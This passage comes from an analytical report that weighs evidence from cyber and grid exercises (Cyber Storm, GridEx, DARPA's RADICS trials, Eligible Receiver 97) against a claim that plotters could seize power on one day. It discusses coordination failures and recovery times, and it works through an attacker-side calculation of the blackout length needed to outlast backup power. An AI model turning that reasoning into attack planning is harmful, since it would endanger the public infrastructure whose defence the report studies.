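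The absences matter because the most important number in a cascade is how long the dependent service can last without grid power, and the company that runs the service has that information. An electricity utility may know that it supplies a compressor station without knowing whether the station has a generator, how much fuel is in the tank, or whether the pipeline company can route gas another way. If no one from the gas company takes part, exercise control has to supply the answers or leave the questions out, so the simulated failure spreads exactly as far as the electricity industry's planners expect.

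Leaving companies out of an exercise could make its scenario too pessimistic, if the planners overlook generators and workarounds that a gas company would have used at once. It could also make the scenario too optimistic. An absent water company might have revealed that its backup pumps rely on the same fuel supplier as the telephone exchange, and that neither operator had considered what would happen if both needed fuel on the same night.

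Some electricity companies also sell gas or run water systems, which gives them some relevant knowledge, and the 7 percent figure covers only coordination with outside water utilities. But staff in another department of the same firm are much easier to reach than strangers at another company, so successful coordination inside one firm is weak evidence about the rest of a region.

Gas and water companies took part in GridEx VIII, but local play may not have changed as much. Minnkota's outside partners included a county emergency office, a state intelligence centre, the regional grid operator, a neighbouring utility and an air force base. This was progress, because in earlier years, Allard said, players might have said they would call the county without actually calling. But the partners Fladhammer names don't include a telephone company, gas pipeline or water utility, even though communications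 faltered in the scenario.

A single utility could run a better test without a continental exercise. It could ask its main gas, water and telephone companies for real figures on how long their backup power lasts, then assume a power cut of a given length and work out which services would fail and in what order. It could also run the backup generators to see whether they last as long as their owners think. NERC's next opportunity to encourage such tests is GridEx IX in 2027.

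## How coordination between organisations broke down

An outage spreads further and lasts longer when the people who could contain it don't work together. A telephone company that hears about malware at a neighbouring company before it spreads can disconnect the systems they share. The Cyber Storm exercise reports are the longest public record of how American organisations work together to contain such problems, and they discuss coordination more than anything else.

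Four problems keep coming up. Responders don't see that separate incidents belong to one attack, they hold back information that others need, they don't know who is in charge, and they can't reach the right people. Most of the evidence comes from watching what players did, such as whom they decided to call.

### Recognising separate incidents as one attack

Each organisation sees only what happens on its own network, so somebody has to compare reports to discover that one attacker has hit a bank, a railway and a ministry. A hundred organisations comparing reports in pairs would need 4,950 conversations (100 × 99 / 2). Governments and industries therefore set up central bodies that collect reports from everyone. A central body needs only a hundred links, but a large attack can generate more messages than it can handle.

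Coordination between organisations broke down in Cyber Storm I, in February 2006. The planners invented a loose coalition of well-financed activist hackers who attacked energy, transport and technology companies. The hackers also attacked government systems, to hinder the official response and undermine public confidence. That part of the scenario resembles an attack on the day a group seizes power, though the hackers wanted to protest against globalisation, not to govern. Exercise control sent the players more than 700 scripted messages by email and telephone, and the players had to work out that the incidents described in them belonged to a single campaign.

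Players coped fairly well with single attacks, according to DHS's *Cyber Storm Exercise Report* (2006), but they treated most incidents as "individual and discrete events". US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, was the central body and received so many messages that it couldn't maintain an overall picture and analyse the attacks at the same time. The interagency group above it had too few technical experts and borrowed some from US-CERT, which made US-CERT's own shortage worse.

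DHS also describes a case that went better. A state's chief information security officer faced a break-in at a medical database and state services that were failing or behaving erratically. The officer consulted the state governments' information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a counterpart of the electricity industry's E-ISAC, and learned that six other states had similar trouble. The governor then activated the state's emergency operations centre. DHS calls this a sample scenario, so it isn't clear how much of it the players did unprompted.

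Participants in the second exercise, in March 2008, made similar complaints. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, attended the exercise and interviewed participants. In GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008), one official said the number of email alerts was hard to handle. Another participant complained that US-CERT had sent out information without resolving conflicts in the data, even after an ISAC contacted it.

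The scenario in CISA's 2018 exercise, *Cyber Storm VI*, was a flaw in a microprocessor used in all kinds of devices. Cars wouldn't start and factory robots malfunctioned. The first people to notice worked on shop floors and in customer call centres, and many of the symptoms didn't look like a cyberattack. Some organisations took longer than expected to alert their security teams. Some car makers and other manufacturers concentrated on their own response and missed the similarities with attacks on other companies. Sharing information is especially useful when companies have the same fault, because a fix that works at one will probably work at the others.

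Four years later, players still often didn't know how far the attack had spread and relied partly on the exercise's simulated social media to find out, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII* (2022). The same problem arose within companies, many of which handled the attacks on their office computers and their industrial machinery as separate incidents.

In Cyber Storm IX (2024), the attackers exploited badly configured cloud services, mainly in the food and agriculture sector. Many customers were surprised by how little cloud providers can see of what customers keep and run on their systems, which can make it hard for providers to notice that many customers have the same problem. Provider staff sat with exercise control, ready to help, but received far fewer enquiries than expected. Some organisations hadn't discovered the cloud attack by the time the exercise ended, and CISA adds that others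 may have had enough expertise not to need help.

Some coordination did improve. In 2018 drug makers, chemical companies and car makers each pooled information through their own industry bodies, whose staff then passed it on to other industries. In 2022 seven agencies from five countries wrote a joint advisory during the exercise, a first for Cyber Storm. CISA took this as proof that the process for approving such warnings had matured since Cyber Storm 2020. The central bodies seem to have become better at passing on what they know, but they still depend on victims noticing an attack and reporting it.

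Players in an exercise also know that an attack is coming, whereas a real victim may spend the first hours blaming a faulty update, so real attacks could take longer to recognise than these results suggest. But on the day of a seizure, anyone would notice that the ministries, the police and the telephones had all failed within an hour. Delays in comparing evidence between organisations would help plotters more in the months beforehand, when the only signs of them might be a few odd log entries at unconnected organisations. Cyber Storm can hardly test whether organisations would connect those signs in three days of live play.

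### Sharing sensitive information

An organisation that releases information bears most of the risk, while others get most of the benefit. An intelligence agency may expose a source, and a company that admits to a break-in may face lawsuits and lose customers. Both therefore hold information back, or spend hours getting approval to release it, even though everyone would be safer if everyone shared.

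In 2006, players had trouble sharing information from classified sources. In 2008, a company representative told GAO it wasn't clear how information became classified or what companies were allowed to see. The government's web portal wasn't secure enough for secret information, and access was too restricted for it to be much use for sharing with companies. Players also lost an encrypted communications system that DHS had developed for the exercise. Several said the technology had failed, while DHS said it had switched the system off because of security concerns.

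The sharing of classified intelligence had improved by 2018, when Cyber Storm VI ran alongside ICE STORM, a classified exercise for the intelligence agencies. Intelligence staff wrote reports with a "tear line", which separates the secret text from a version that people without clearance may read. According to CISA, the agencies had previously released little beyond technical traces of an attack, often without enough context. This time they included context that was useful to responders, and companies received it through ordinary government alerts. Tear lines worked again in 2022, though players said it was still hard to declassify useful information in time.

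In 2024, players complained mostly about information that wasn't secret. Government and industry mark such material with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that specify how widely recipients may share it. Players from across the exercise, including the intelligence community, agreed that choosing a label took too long and that much of the supposedly sensitive material was already public or had come from private companies.

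ISACs told CISA they found it particularly frustrating when they passed a member's sensitive information to the government and the government then asked them not to share it with their other members. After such a request, an ISAC can't warn the rest of its industry about an attack that one of its members has reported.

Company lawyers and executives often limited what staff could report. Players who did report an incident during the exercise heard nothing back, so they saw little point in reporting the next one. Cyber Storm IX left out the mandatory reporting rules that the United States was then drafting, so it didn't test whether a legal duty would change this. Such a duty would bring in more information, but it wouldn't by itself speed up warnings.

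During GridEx, staff had no access to the secure system for sharing information. Opening an account is normally easy, but during an attack the person who approves accounts may be busy responding or unable to log in.

These delays are of limited relevance to the seizure-day claim. They could help plotters stay hidden, because a warning from the first victim might never reach the others. But once services are down, restoring them depends less on secret information, because a company can rebuild its own servers without knowing what an intelligence agency knows about the attackers.

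### Knowing who is in charge

Private companies own much of America's infrastructure, many agencies oversee it, and each state has its own emergency arrangements. In a major cyber incident, the FBI leads the federal investigation, CISA leads federal help for victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads federal intelligence work. A temporary body, the Cyber Unified Coordination Group, is supposed to coordinate them. Confusion is most likely before the group has formed, when each agency knows only its own part.

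In the 2006 exercise, the two interagency groups then in place activated and worked together constructively. But people outside the groups, including some in government, didn't understand when the groups would activate or what to do when they did. ISAC staff told GAO much the same two years later. Police and other investigators added that players may not have reported incidents to them properly, although most scenarios involved crimes.

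The government responded with a National Cyber Incident Response Plan. DHS describes Cyber Storm III, in September 2010, as the main test of the new plan. AFCEA's *Cyberattack Preparation Addresses Multiple Threats* reports that players were also the first to use a new centre for coordinating the response to real incidents. CISA records another large test in November 2011, part of the Cyber Storm IV series, with two days of distributed play and simulated meetings of the coordination group's staff and senior officials.

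Under the old version of the plan, government and company staff in the coordination group had met regularly to compare what they knew, and this had worked. A new version in December 2016 gave companies no direct way into the group, and in 2018 many of them wondered whether the government would contact them at all in a real attack. The exercise couldn't show whether it would, because a shortage of time and a real incident kept the group from fully forming.

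In 2022, for the first time in the series, the coordination group formed because events in the scenario called for it, and it held several daily conference calls. This was progress, but the national plan had little influence on what companies did. Companies pointed out that the plan was older than CISA, which now had a leading role in it, and that it didn't fully explain how CISA and the FBI would divide the work. A second coordination group was dealing with real events the same week, but the exercise didn't test how two groups would work side by side.

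In 2024 time ran out again before players could see the coordination group fully at work. Agencies also disagreed about the attack's severity, with CISA and its partners scoring it "High" while a group convened by the National Security Council thought "Severe" was more realistic. The disagreement probably mattered little, because the council's group recommended forming the coordination group anyway. But problems with scoring may be older. A news article in Sonecon's *DHS urged to update preparations for multiple cyberattacks* (2022), apparently written before the 2016 plan, reports a subcommittee's complaint that Cyber Storm III had exposed faults in the threat ratings that nobody had fixed.

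The staffing problems in 2024 look more serious than the argument over the score. Some important agencies gave no assessment because they couldn't spare the people. Outside a few industries such as defence, the departments meant to lead in each industry lacked the knowledge and resources to coordinate a technical response. CISA wasn't sure which of its own offices should be the main contact for foreign governments. Responding to a simultaneous attack on many industries would require all of these people at once.

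The exercises are good evidence of confusion before the coordination group forms, but much weaker evidence about what the group could achieve afterwards. A hospital can start restoring its records without the group. The group matters more for decisions that no single organisation can make, such as which organisation gets the few available specialists first.

American law provides a clearer chain of command for the power grid. After the President declares a grid security emergency, the Secretary of Energy can order utilities to take measures to protect or restore the grid. But GridEx has revealed uncertainty about how these orders would work in practice. An order helps only if it reaches the control room in time and operators can carry it out with their equipment. In a coup, utilities might also have to decide whose orders were valid.

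Cyber Europe, the exercise run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, tested coordination across borders in June 2026. About 5,000 experts dealt with simulated attacks on rail and maritime transport. It was the first test of the crisis plan that the EU adopted in 2025, which sets out what national and European bodies should do in a large cyber incident. A good way to judge the plan would be to measure how long countries took to agree that a railway failure in one and a port failure in another belonged to the same crisis. The number of participants and the choice of industries don't show whether the plan worked.

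The July 2026 war game for US lawmakers, which featured AI-enabled attacks, and a Taiwan simulation reported in October were both set in an international crisis. When the enemy is foreign, officials broadly know which side their colleagues are on and only have to settle who does what. If the plotters were inside the country, officials couldn't be sure of their colleagues' loyalty. In the July game, the decisions were also made by legislators, who wouldn't run the response to a real attack. The game can show which options politicians would favour, but not whether the agencies below them could carry those options out together.

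### Reaching people when normal channels fail

Organisations' contact lists, email and conference calls usually depend on networks that an attacker may disable. A backup helps only if it works without those networks and people already know how to use it. Even then, the person who answers has to trust the caller. In a 2006 exercise, players struggled to find out whom to contact at unfamiliar organisations and to establish trust with strangers during a crisis.

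Many players that year also noticed how much they relied on communications that could fail, but the exercise tested backups for only a few players. The rest struggled to navigate unfamiliar agencies even with working telephones and email. A real attack that disabled the telephones would presumably have made this worse, though the exercise doesn't show by how much.

Difficulty contacting other organisations eased sooner than the other coordination problems. After the first exercise, DHS bought satellite phones and drew up a contact list of experts in government and industry. Participants told GAO that by the second exercise they had a much better idea of whom to contact. But one company representative still didn't know how to reach US-CERT, and other participants hadn't heard that it had raised its alert level.

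In 2024, some organisations found that their main channel didn't work and that they had no second one on record. Others had no set process for whom to call or when. Larger companies and state governments wanted a separate channel for emergencies, and participants suggested Slack, a workplace chat service, among other tools. Slack is a cloud service, so it might not be a safe backup during an attack on the cloud.

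Contracts also hindered coordination. Many organisations buy cloud services through a reseller, so they had no direct contact at the cloud provider. Most hadn't read their service agreements closely before the exercise, and several learned during it how long the provider might take to restore a locked account and what documents it would ask for. An administrator locked out of every account may also be unable to access those documents.

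GridEx has shown how local government can make coordination harder. One utility had to deal with 80 counties. If each county has its own emergency manager and a call takes five minutes, one person would need nearly seven hours to call them all, and by then the information given to the first counties would be out of date. Ten callers could finish in 40 minutes, and a conference call could reach every county at once if the counties had agreed on one beforehand.

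In another GridEx case, emergency calls went to the wrong jurisdiction. This is harder to notice than a dead line because somebody answers, and the mistake is discovered only when that person turns out to be responsible for a different area.

Players often got around these obstacles through people they already knew. In 2024 state governments preferred to deal with familiar staff at CISA's regional offices, and organisations that knew someone at their cloud provider found it easier to get help. In 2022 real events kept some senior leaders away, and in some organisations their deputies made the decisions instead. Plotters would find it hard to disable personal relationships, because people who know each other can still talk on a borrowed phone or meet in person. But these relationships take time to build and not everyone has them, so they would help the state's technology office more than a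 small water company that had never joined an exercise.

### What a recurring finding is worth

Some of these complaints have appeared in Cyber Storm reports for eighteen years. The weaknesses may have lasted just as long, but there are other possible explanations for the repetition.

One possible explanation for the recurring coordination problems is that the exercises keep getting harder. CISA's *Cyber Storm I* promises players "more sophisticated and challenging exercises every two years". Similar results on harder exercises would mean that coordination had improved. The number of players doesn't show whether Cyber Storm has become harder, because the 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2024 editions each had a little over 2,000. The new subject each time makes the scenario unfamiliar, but not necessarily more difficult.

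The same problems may also recur because the participants change. Manufacturers and car companies joined in 2018, water companies in 2022, and many food companies in 2024. An industry that has never practised with the government will probably discover that it doesn't know whom to call, even if every earlier participant has solved that problem. The reports don't separate new participants from returning ones, so a reader can't tell how much of the repetition comes from the new ones.

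The organisers also repeat their stated objectives, which included information sharing in 2018, 2022 and 2024. Evaluators who look for problems with information sharing will nearly always find some in a large exercise that strains its players.

Repeated mentions of poor information sharing in exercise reports are, on their own, weak evidence that the problem has lasted. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a report would mention the problem 95 percent of the time if sharing were as bad as ever, and 80 percent of the time if the problem were mostly cured. Each mention would then multiply the odds of a lasting weakness by 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. Five mentions, one each from 2006, 2008, 2018, 2022 and 2024, would multiply the odds by about 2.4 (1.19^5), raising a starting probability of 50 percent to about 70 percent. The true effect would be smaller, because five reports from one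 series are not really independent.

GAO's audit is stronger evidence because it checked what DHS had done between the first two exercises. DHS had listed 66 activities in response to the lessons of 2006. By June 2008, GAO could confirm that DHS had completed 42 of them. DHS said it had finished one more but couldn't prove it, 16 were under way with no completion date, and 7 had yet to start. DHS had completed 9 of the 11 activities for improving the exercise programme itself, but only 9 of the 16 for recognising linked incidents and 1 of the 5 for public communication. A completed activity could be as modest as holding a meeting or researching secure mobile phones. Some of the problems from 2006 therefore recurred in 2008 because DHS hadn't finished addressing them.

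The content of a finding can also show whether a harder scenario could have produced it. Overload at a central body may reflect only a more demanding script, because it depends on how many incidents the planners release. The slow alerts in 2018 had a lot to do with the choice of unusual devices. But a harder scenario doesn't explain why an organisation has no second communications channel on record, why a plan doesn't say how CISA and the FBI divide their work, or why officials take too long to label information that is already public. These are real weaknesses, at least in the organisations where players found them.

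On a seizure day, the main effect of these coordination failures would be to lengthen the outage. Responders would lose time finding a working channel and someone with the authority to decide, which would give the plotters more time. It is hard to say how much, because CISA wrote in 2024 of "critical lost time" but didn't say how many hours were lost.

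## How long recovery takes

Even when organisers publish a recovery time, they often don't say what had recovered. One blackout has at least four recovery times. *Control time* runs until operators can monitor their system and control its equipment again. *Priority time* runs until selected customers, such as hospitals and military headquarters, have electricity. *General time* runs until most customers have electricity. *Repair time* runs until the utility has replaced its damaged equipment.

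The four don't always come in that order. Workers can restore power to a hospital by throwing switches by hand while the control room's screens are still blank. A headquarters with a good generator hardly loses power. A utility can serve every customer for months with a broken transformer if electricity can reach them by another route.

### The times in the GridEx scripts

GridEx VI and GridEx VII both gave players a long emergency to plan for. All the times below are scripted.

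| Exercise | Time in the scenario | State of the grid | Recovery time it bears on | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridEx VI (2021) | "Two weeks and beyond" | Western grid whole again, but with little spare capacity | Closest to general time | Scripted |
| GridEx VII (2023) | After a month | Electricity market systems still suspended | None of the four, since power can flow without a market | Scripted |
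| GridEx VII (2023) | After a month | Attacked substations still unrepaired | Repair time | Scripted |

These are not forecasts of blackouts lasting two weeks or a month. Two weeks into the GridEx VI scenario, operators have already rejoined the two halves of the grid. A month without markets, or with broken substations, need not be a month without electricity either.

Scripted times like these are plausible only if something real would hold the work up. The main candidates are transformers, fuel, crews and communications.

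A utility that loses a large transformer and has no spare may wait a year or more for a replacement, because manufacturers build each one to order. Malware that only opens a circuit breaker leaves the transformer intact and doesn't cause this delay.

Fuel supply affects how quickly priority services recover, because hospitals and telephone exchanges need diesel deliveries once their own tanks run low. The Cabinet Office's *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)*, part of the British government's public register of national risks, calls it vital that priority users can get fuel and that suppliers can move it quickly across the country.

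When a utility can't trust its computers, the number of crews limits how quickly it can recover. Suppose it has 300 substations and 20 crews, and each visit takes two hours including the drive. Switching everything by hand then takes 30 hours (300 × 2 / 20). If crews also spend four hours checking each substation for malware, the job takes 90 hours (300 × 6 / 20). These figures are invented, but they show how malware checks could triple recovery time even when an attack damages no equipment.

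Communications affect every stage of recovery, because operators have to agree each step of a restart with people at other sites. The GridEx VI tabletop included a widespread loss of landlines and mobile phones. Utility Dive reported that participants agreed losing communications would "essentially halt the grid restoration process". This was their informed opinion, and nobody tried to restore a grid without telephones. Brandon Wales of CISA said the report didn't imply there were no backups, since utilities have satellite phones and mobile radios. He said the important thing was to know the minimum each location needs to restore power. That minimum may be quite low, because a restart depends on short spoken instructions.

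### Restarting a dead grid

When part of a grid fails, operators can usually bring in power from a neighbouring area. If the neighbouring areas are down as well, operators need a black start, which means restarting the grid without outside power. This is slow because most large power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls before they can produce any. Gary Seifert, an engineer who helped to build the Plum Island test grid, said that any generator bigger than 30 or 40 megawatts needs a smaller one to start it (Sobczak 2018, *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test*).

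Operators begin restarting a blacked-out grid with a small diesel or gas unit that can start without power from the grid. They send its output along a cranking path, a chain of lines and substations leading to a larger power station, which then starts and feeds the next. They reconnect customers in small blocks along the way, because a sudden jump in demand could shut the generators down again. This leaves several separate islands of power. Before joining two islands, operators have to synchronise them by matching their voltages and the timing of their alternating current. Joining them out of step can damage equipment or black out both.

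Grid operators regularly rehearse restoring power. In May 2026 PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, held a two-day drill that simulated a loss of power across its whole area. About 250 people took part each day, using PJM's training simulator and, where possible, their own. *2026 PJM Spring RTO Restoration Drill Summary* (Thomas, 2026) reports that communication was good overall, that the use of alternative cranking paths was a positive, and that some restoration plans needed minor updates.

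Thomas gives no restoration times for the PJM drill, and the conditions were favorable. PJM had checked everyone's phone numbers the day before, and Thomas mentions no attacker in the system. The drill tested whether operators knew the procedure when they could call each other and trust their instruments. It also took place in spring conditions, and PJM is considering a winter version after a study by NERC and federal regulators recommended practising restoration in extreme cold.

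### Black start under attack: the RADICS trials

DARPA's Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems (RADICS) programme set out to learn whether utilities could restart a grid while attackers were still inside it. The programme cost $118 million over five years. According to Daily Energy Insider, its goal was to restore electrical service within seven days of a major attack. RADICS held seven exercises, the first two in laboratories and later ones on Plum Island, where organisers could isolate a small grid from the wider one.

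That grid was real, with overhead lines carrying 13,200 volts, substations in trailers, and 40 or 50 circuit breakers. Volunteers from utilities tried to restart it with the help of researchers who had built new security tools, while a red team attacked them.

The best-documented trial ran from 1 to 7 November 2018 and involved more than 100 people. In its scenario, the power had already been off for a month, long enough to drain the backup batteries at power stations and substations. The Secretary of Energy had ordered Utility B, one of two fictional utilities, A and B, to keep one building powered whatever else happened. The building, a derelict laboratory, stood in for a site such as a hospital or military base. Fan-driven inflatable figures on its roof showed whether it had power.

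Utility B didn't trust its computers, so it first sent workers to flip switches by hand, which restored power to the building. Utility A built a cranking path to provide support. Reporters who visited on the sixth day gave different accounts of what happened next. CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats* describes the teams as still struggling to stabilise the two utilities' grids. Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* (2018) reports that the utilities had been supplying the building together until an attack knocked one of them out. The organisers also released a data-wiping attack that day, and the teams had to rebuild much of their network configuration. They had restored power to the building by the end of the seventh day, according to Walter Weiss, who ran the programme.

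The red team launched harder attacks whenever the defenders were doing too well, so the finishing time does not measure how long a black start takes under attack, even though it matches the programme's goal. The red team had prepared about ten days of attacks for a seven-day exercise. Defense One concluded that the operators were "nearly foreordained" to succeed narrowly. The attacks and repairs were real, but the finishing time was close to scripted. Weiss was open about this, and said the main aim was to find the limits of the tools.

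The delays during the exercise are better evidence because nobody planned their length. The researchers spent an entire day chasing a suspected cyberattack that turned out to be an ordinary quirk of the grid. Each time a tool needed adjusting, its makers lost an hour or two waiting for the ferry. Defense One pointed out that in a real blackout, with too few experts to cover every site, the wait could be days or more.

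Bloomberg Businessweek's *What Happens When Russian Hackers Come for the Electrical Grid* describes similar trouble across the series. In one case the attackers dimmed a device's screen, and the recovery crew wasted time diagnosing equipment that only seemed dead. In another exercise the defenders restored the whole test grid, but it crashed again moments later.

A restart under attack can therefore fail after it seems to have succeeded. Brian Lynn, a PJM trainer who advised DARPA, compared it to repairing hurricane damage "while it's still on top of you". Bloomberg Businessweek suggests that attackers who stay in the system could stretch a blackout from hours to weeks. The trials are much better evidence that attackers could prolong a blackout than that they could make it last weeks. On Plum Island the organisers could have the red team resume its attack whenever they liked, whereas real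 attackers might lose their access once crews disconnected the network and switched by hand.

The small size of the test grid is another reason not to apply its recovery times to a real one. Fewer than a hundred breakers on one island are much easier to inspect than the equipment of a national grid. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) estimates that utilities without working control software would spend weeks building models of tens of thousands of points on the grid by hand, though it later gives a figure of several days. Carnegie Mellon University researchers in the programme wrote software that builds these models in seconds or minutes on a laptop. If it works as well outside the trials, it will remove part of the delay. In other ways Plum Island was unusually hard, since few real recoveries would start after a month without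 power and with every backup battery flat.

Later trials made the task more complicated. In the sixth, three utilities each had to restore their own cranking path before they could join up (Information Trust Institute, *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration*, 2020). The seventh, in October 2020, lasted five days, and many participants joined remotely because of the pandemic. Utility volunteers and National Guard members ran the tools themselves instead of relying on researchers. This was progress, because waiting for researchers had been one of the main delays in 2018. DARPA reported that the tools could catch threats on the grid, but it gave no restoration time.

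### Liberty Eclipse

The 2018 trial was also the second half of Liberty Eclipse, the Department of Energy exercise that later adopted much of the RADICS approach. The first half, a tabletop exercise in October, ended with a fictional president declaring a grid emergency. The energy secretary's order about the building came out of that discussion. This design let officials see what one of their decisions would require of the people carrying it out.

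The Department of Energy held its first full-scale Liberty Eclipse exercise in 2022. Six utilities took part the following year on a test grid with live electricity and commercial protection equipment, according to the department's *Practicing Defense and Resilience at Liberty Eclipse*. *DOE trains utilities, protection teams to defend the grid on Plum Island* (Huffman, 2026) describes a five-day edition with more than 300 people on site. Three blue teams kept substations running through continuous attacks, which caused power fluctuations and strained the equipment. The teams used their usual tools and procedures, so their recovery times would be better evidence about real utilities than times achieved with experimental tools.

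The organisers collect data to help utilities judge their own performance and may well have timed the recoveries, but Huffman reports no recovery times. Publishing them would have a drawback, because a utility that expected outsiders to see its slowest times might send its best team or not take part.

### Britain's plans for a national power failure

Exercise Mighty Oak rehearsed what Britain would have to do if its whole electricity grid failed. In a Commons exchange in April 2025, after the blackout in Spain and Portugal, a shadow minister who had taken part welcomed the government's confirmation that it was still carrying out the exercise's recommendations (Westminster Brief).

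The government's published recovery times for such a failure are planning assumptions, not results from Mighty Oak. The Cabinet Office expects small pockets of customers to get intermittent power within a few hours, and a large share of demand to be back on a "skeletal network" within a few days. Full restoration could take up to seven days, but critical services might need several months to recover, depending on the cause and the damage.

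Critical services could take longer to recover than the electricity supply, because a water works or a hospital may have broken equipment or corrupted records that the return of mains power doesn't repair. Some services can't begin to recover until the power is back.

Britain will also have a binding target from 31 December 2026. NESO's *Assurance Framework 2025–26* (2024) explains that the National Energy System Operator must then be able to restore 60 percent of electricity demand in each region within 24 hours and all of it within five days. The target measures total demand and doesn't specify which users get power back first. A region could therefore meet the 24-hour target with factories running and the police still on generators, though no sensible operator would choose that.

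NESO has a duty to meet its five-day figure, while the Cabinet Office's seven days allows for things going badly, so the two don't contradict each other. NESO's *What is restoration?* notes that Great Britain has never had a national power cut, so neither figure is based on experience of restoring the whole grid from nothing. Government departments across the country have prepared for the longer outage in a series of exercises under Programme Yarrow, a confidential plan for week-long blackouts, The Independent reported in *Government ‘war games’ emergency plans to cope with week-long blackouts*. The plan prioritised food, water and shelter for the young and the elderly.

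### Fifteen minutes on a virtual grid

Cyber Coalition 2026 had by far the shortest recovery time. One of Ireland's two teams turned red on the exercise map for about 10 to 15 minutes before regaining control, while the other stayed green throughout. The figures come from Sandra Murphy, a regimental sergeant major in the Irish Defence Forces, as reported in Head Topics' *Nato Cyber Coalition 2026 Tests National Digital Defenses Amid AI Threats* (2026), a condensed version of an Irish Times report. The Irish contingent included eighteen people from the electricity company ESB, its largest group so far, so some of the defenders knew the real grid well.

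This result was measured, but it covers only the time taken to regain control. On a virtual grid, nobody has to start a generator, drive to a substation or find a spare transformer. Real customers might have waited much longer for their power, or might not have lost it at all, because equipment can keep running while operators are locked out.

The result also comes from only two teams, one red and one green, so it shows that prepared defenders can recover quickly but is weak evidence of how often they would. NATO doesn't run Cyber Coalition as a competition, so it has no particular reason to publish a table of how long each country's teams were down.

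### The recovery time that matters on a seizure day

Recovery from the same attack could take minutes, days or much longer, depending on what is measured. Operators might regain control of their computers in 15 minutes, reconnect most customers over three days and wait a year for a transformer. An estimate of the seizure-day claim would be wrong if it were based on applying the longest of these times to the institutions that could resist.

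A group that has to win within hours or days needs courts, police and army commands to be unable to act during that time. These institutions would be high on most lists for emergency power, and many have generators, so the time taken to restore power to priority users matters most. Repairs that take months are mainly a problem for whoever governs afterwards.

If plotters want every institution on their list to be without electricity for the same T hours, and the best-prepared has B hours of backup power, the blackout must last at least B + T hours. To keep the police headquarters with two days of diesel dark for 12 hours, they would need a blackout of 60 hours (48 + 12). If NESO met its new target, it would have restored 60 percent of demand in every region a day and a half before that blackout ended.

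Plotters could avoid the wait by attacking the headquarters' own computers, but they would need another break-in, and the officers inside would still have lights and radios. Control time matters in this case, and it would have to be much longer than the 15 minutes at Cyber Coalition.

In the Plum Island exercise, teams restored power to the highest-priority building by hand early on, but had to restore it again on the last day. Attackers who could cut the power again at the right time wouldn't need one long blackout. They would still need access that survived the first repairs, and people free to use it while the group was also trying to take over a government.

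Generators may also fail to start. Since 2021, US law has required each military branch to hold at least five "Black Start Exercises" a year, through 2027, to test how bases cope with losing power. MIT News reported that researchers from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, who help run the exercises, have recently metered electricity before, during and after an exercise to find faults that would otherwise stay hidden. A base that finds such a fault can ask for money to fix it, so it may restore its priority functions faster in the next blackout than the exercise suggested.

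## What live attackers achieved against real and simulated networks

Recovery times matter only if an attack succeeds, and the planners of GridEx and Cyber Storm decide in advance that it does. In other tests, organisers let skilled people attack real or simulated computers and measure whether they succeed. These tests are the best public evidence on how far attackers can get and how long they can hide. They also give some idea of how many people an attack takes, which matters a great deal for a claim about a small group.

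### Eligible Receiver 97

From 9 to 13 June 1997, a red team from the National Security Agency broke into US military computers. Most of the defenders didn't know an exercise was under way.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a set of declassified briefing slides held by the National Security Archive in Washington, labels the attack on power and telephone systems "Simulated" and only the intrusion into defence computers "Actual". This contradicts some accounts that credit the team with much more. The Los Angeles Times' *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack* reported that about 30 NSA specialists had taken less than three months to penetrate computers controlling the electrical grids of Los Angeles, Washington and other big cities.

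Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* likewise describes the attacks on the cities as a tabletop game that supplied events for the real intrusion. The newspaper's claim is also hard to reconcile with the ground rules it describes, which limited the red team to unclassified government systems. The planners did base the simulated attacks on a public-source assessment of real weaknesses. So the exercise produced an expert opinion that city power grids were vulnerable in 1997, but it didn't test that opinion.

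A third part of the exercise took place away from computers. Participants playing North Korean special forces hijacked a real ship at sea, according to Martelle's *Eligible Receiver 97* (2018), and the scenario included hostage-taking at satellite tracking sites. Much of the record is still secret, and a reader could easily mistake parts of the scenario in the released papers for findings. For example, a slide in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *National Pride* gives a fictional intelligence assessment, written for the scenario, that warns of a "significant danger of simultaneous large scale" attack by invented enemies.

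The intrusions into military networks are much better evidence. The red team got into many computer systems with ordinary equipment and commonly available hacking tools. SC Magazine, citing a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reports that the team reached the National Military Command Center on the first day, and that many systems had simple passwords or none. Keith Abernethy, who chose the team's targets, said in a video made after the exercise that the defenders were "on the run" by the third day, and that the team had done only about 30 percent of what it could have.

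It is less clear how much damage the intrusions would have caused in a real crisis. The attack plan included changing and deleting data, stopping services and interrupting email and telephones, but it doesn't show which of these the attackers achieved. Martelle quotes the video as describing a significant effect on the command and control of US forces. That is a serious finding for the seizure-day claim, but it doesn't show that commanders had lost every means of giving orders, or how long recovery would have taken.

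Eligible Receiver is also old, and an attacker today would face an organisation that exists partly because of it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded at the time that the military had little ability to detect cyberattacks and no process for coordinating its defence. In December 1998 the Department of Defense set up a joint task force to coordinate that defence, and the task force eventually became part of US Cyber Command.

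One person, the red team's lawyer Richard Marshall, came under suspicion during the exercise. According to *Episode 15* of the podcast Malicious Life, a colleague noticed him using an encrypted phone and working at strange hours. Marshall's superior then told him he was under investigation for possible espionage. The investigation didn't matter because the red team had legal cover, but real plotters whose colleagues noticed the same behaviour could lose the whole operation, however well they had hidden in the network.

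### How Locked Shields works

In Locked Shields the red team attacks simulated systems, so it can cause damage that no government would allow on a real network. Each blue team defends a set of these systems, which in 2026 included air defence.

The teams have little time to get to know these systems. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Locked Shields 2026* lists training and familiarisation from 13 to 21 April and the exercise itself on 22 and 23 April. The organisers had held a preliminary run with sixteen other teams a month earlier, according to the University of Tartu, which took part in it. A preliminary run lets organisers find faults in the simulated systems and presumably also shows them which attacks work.

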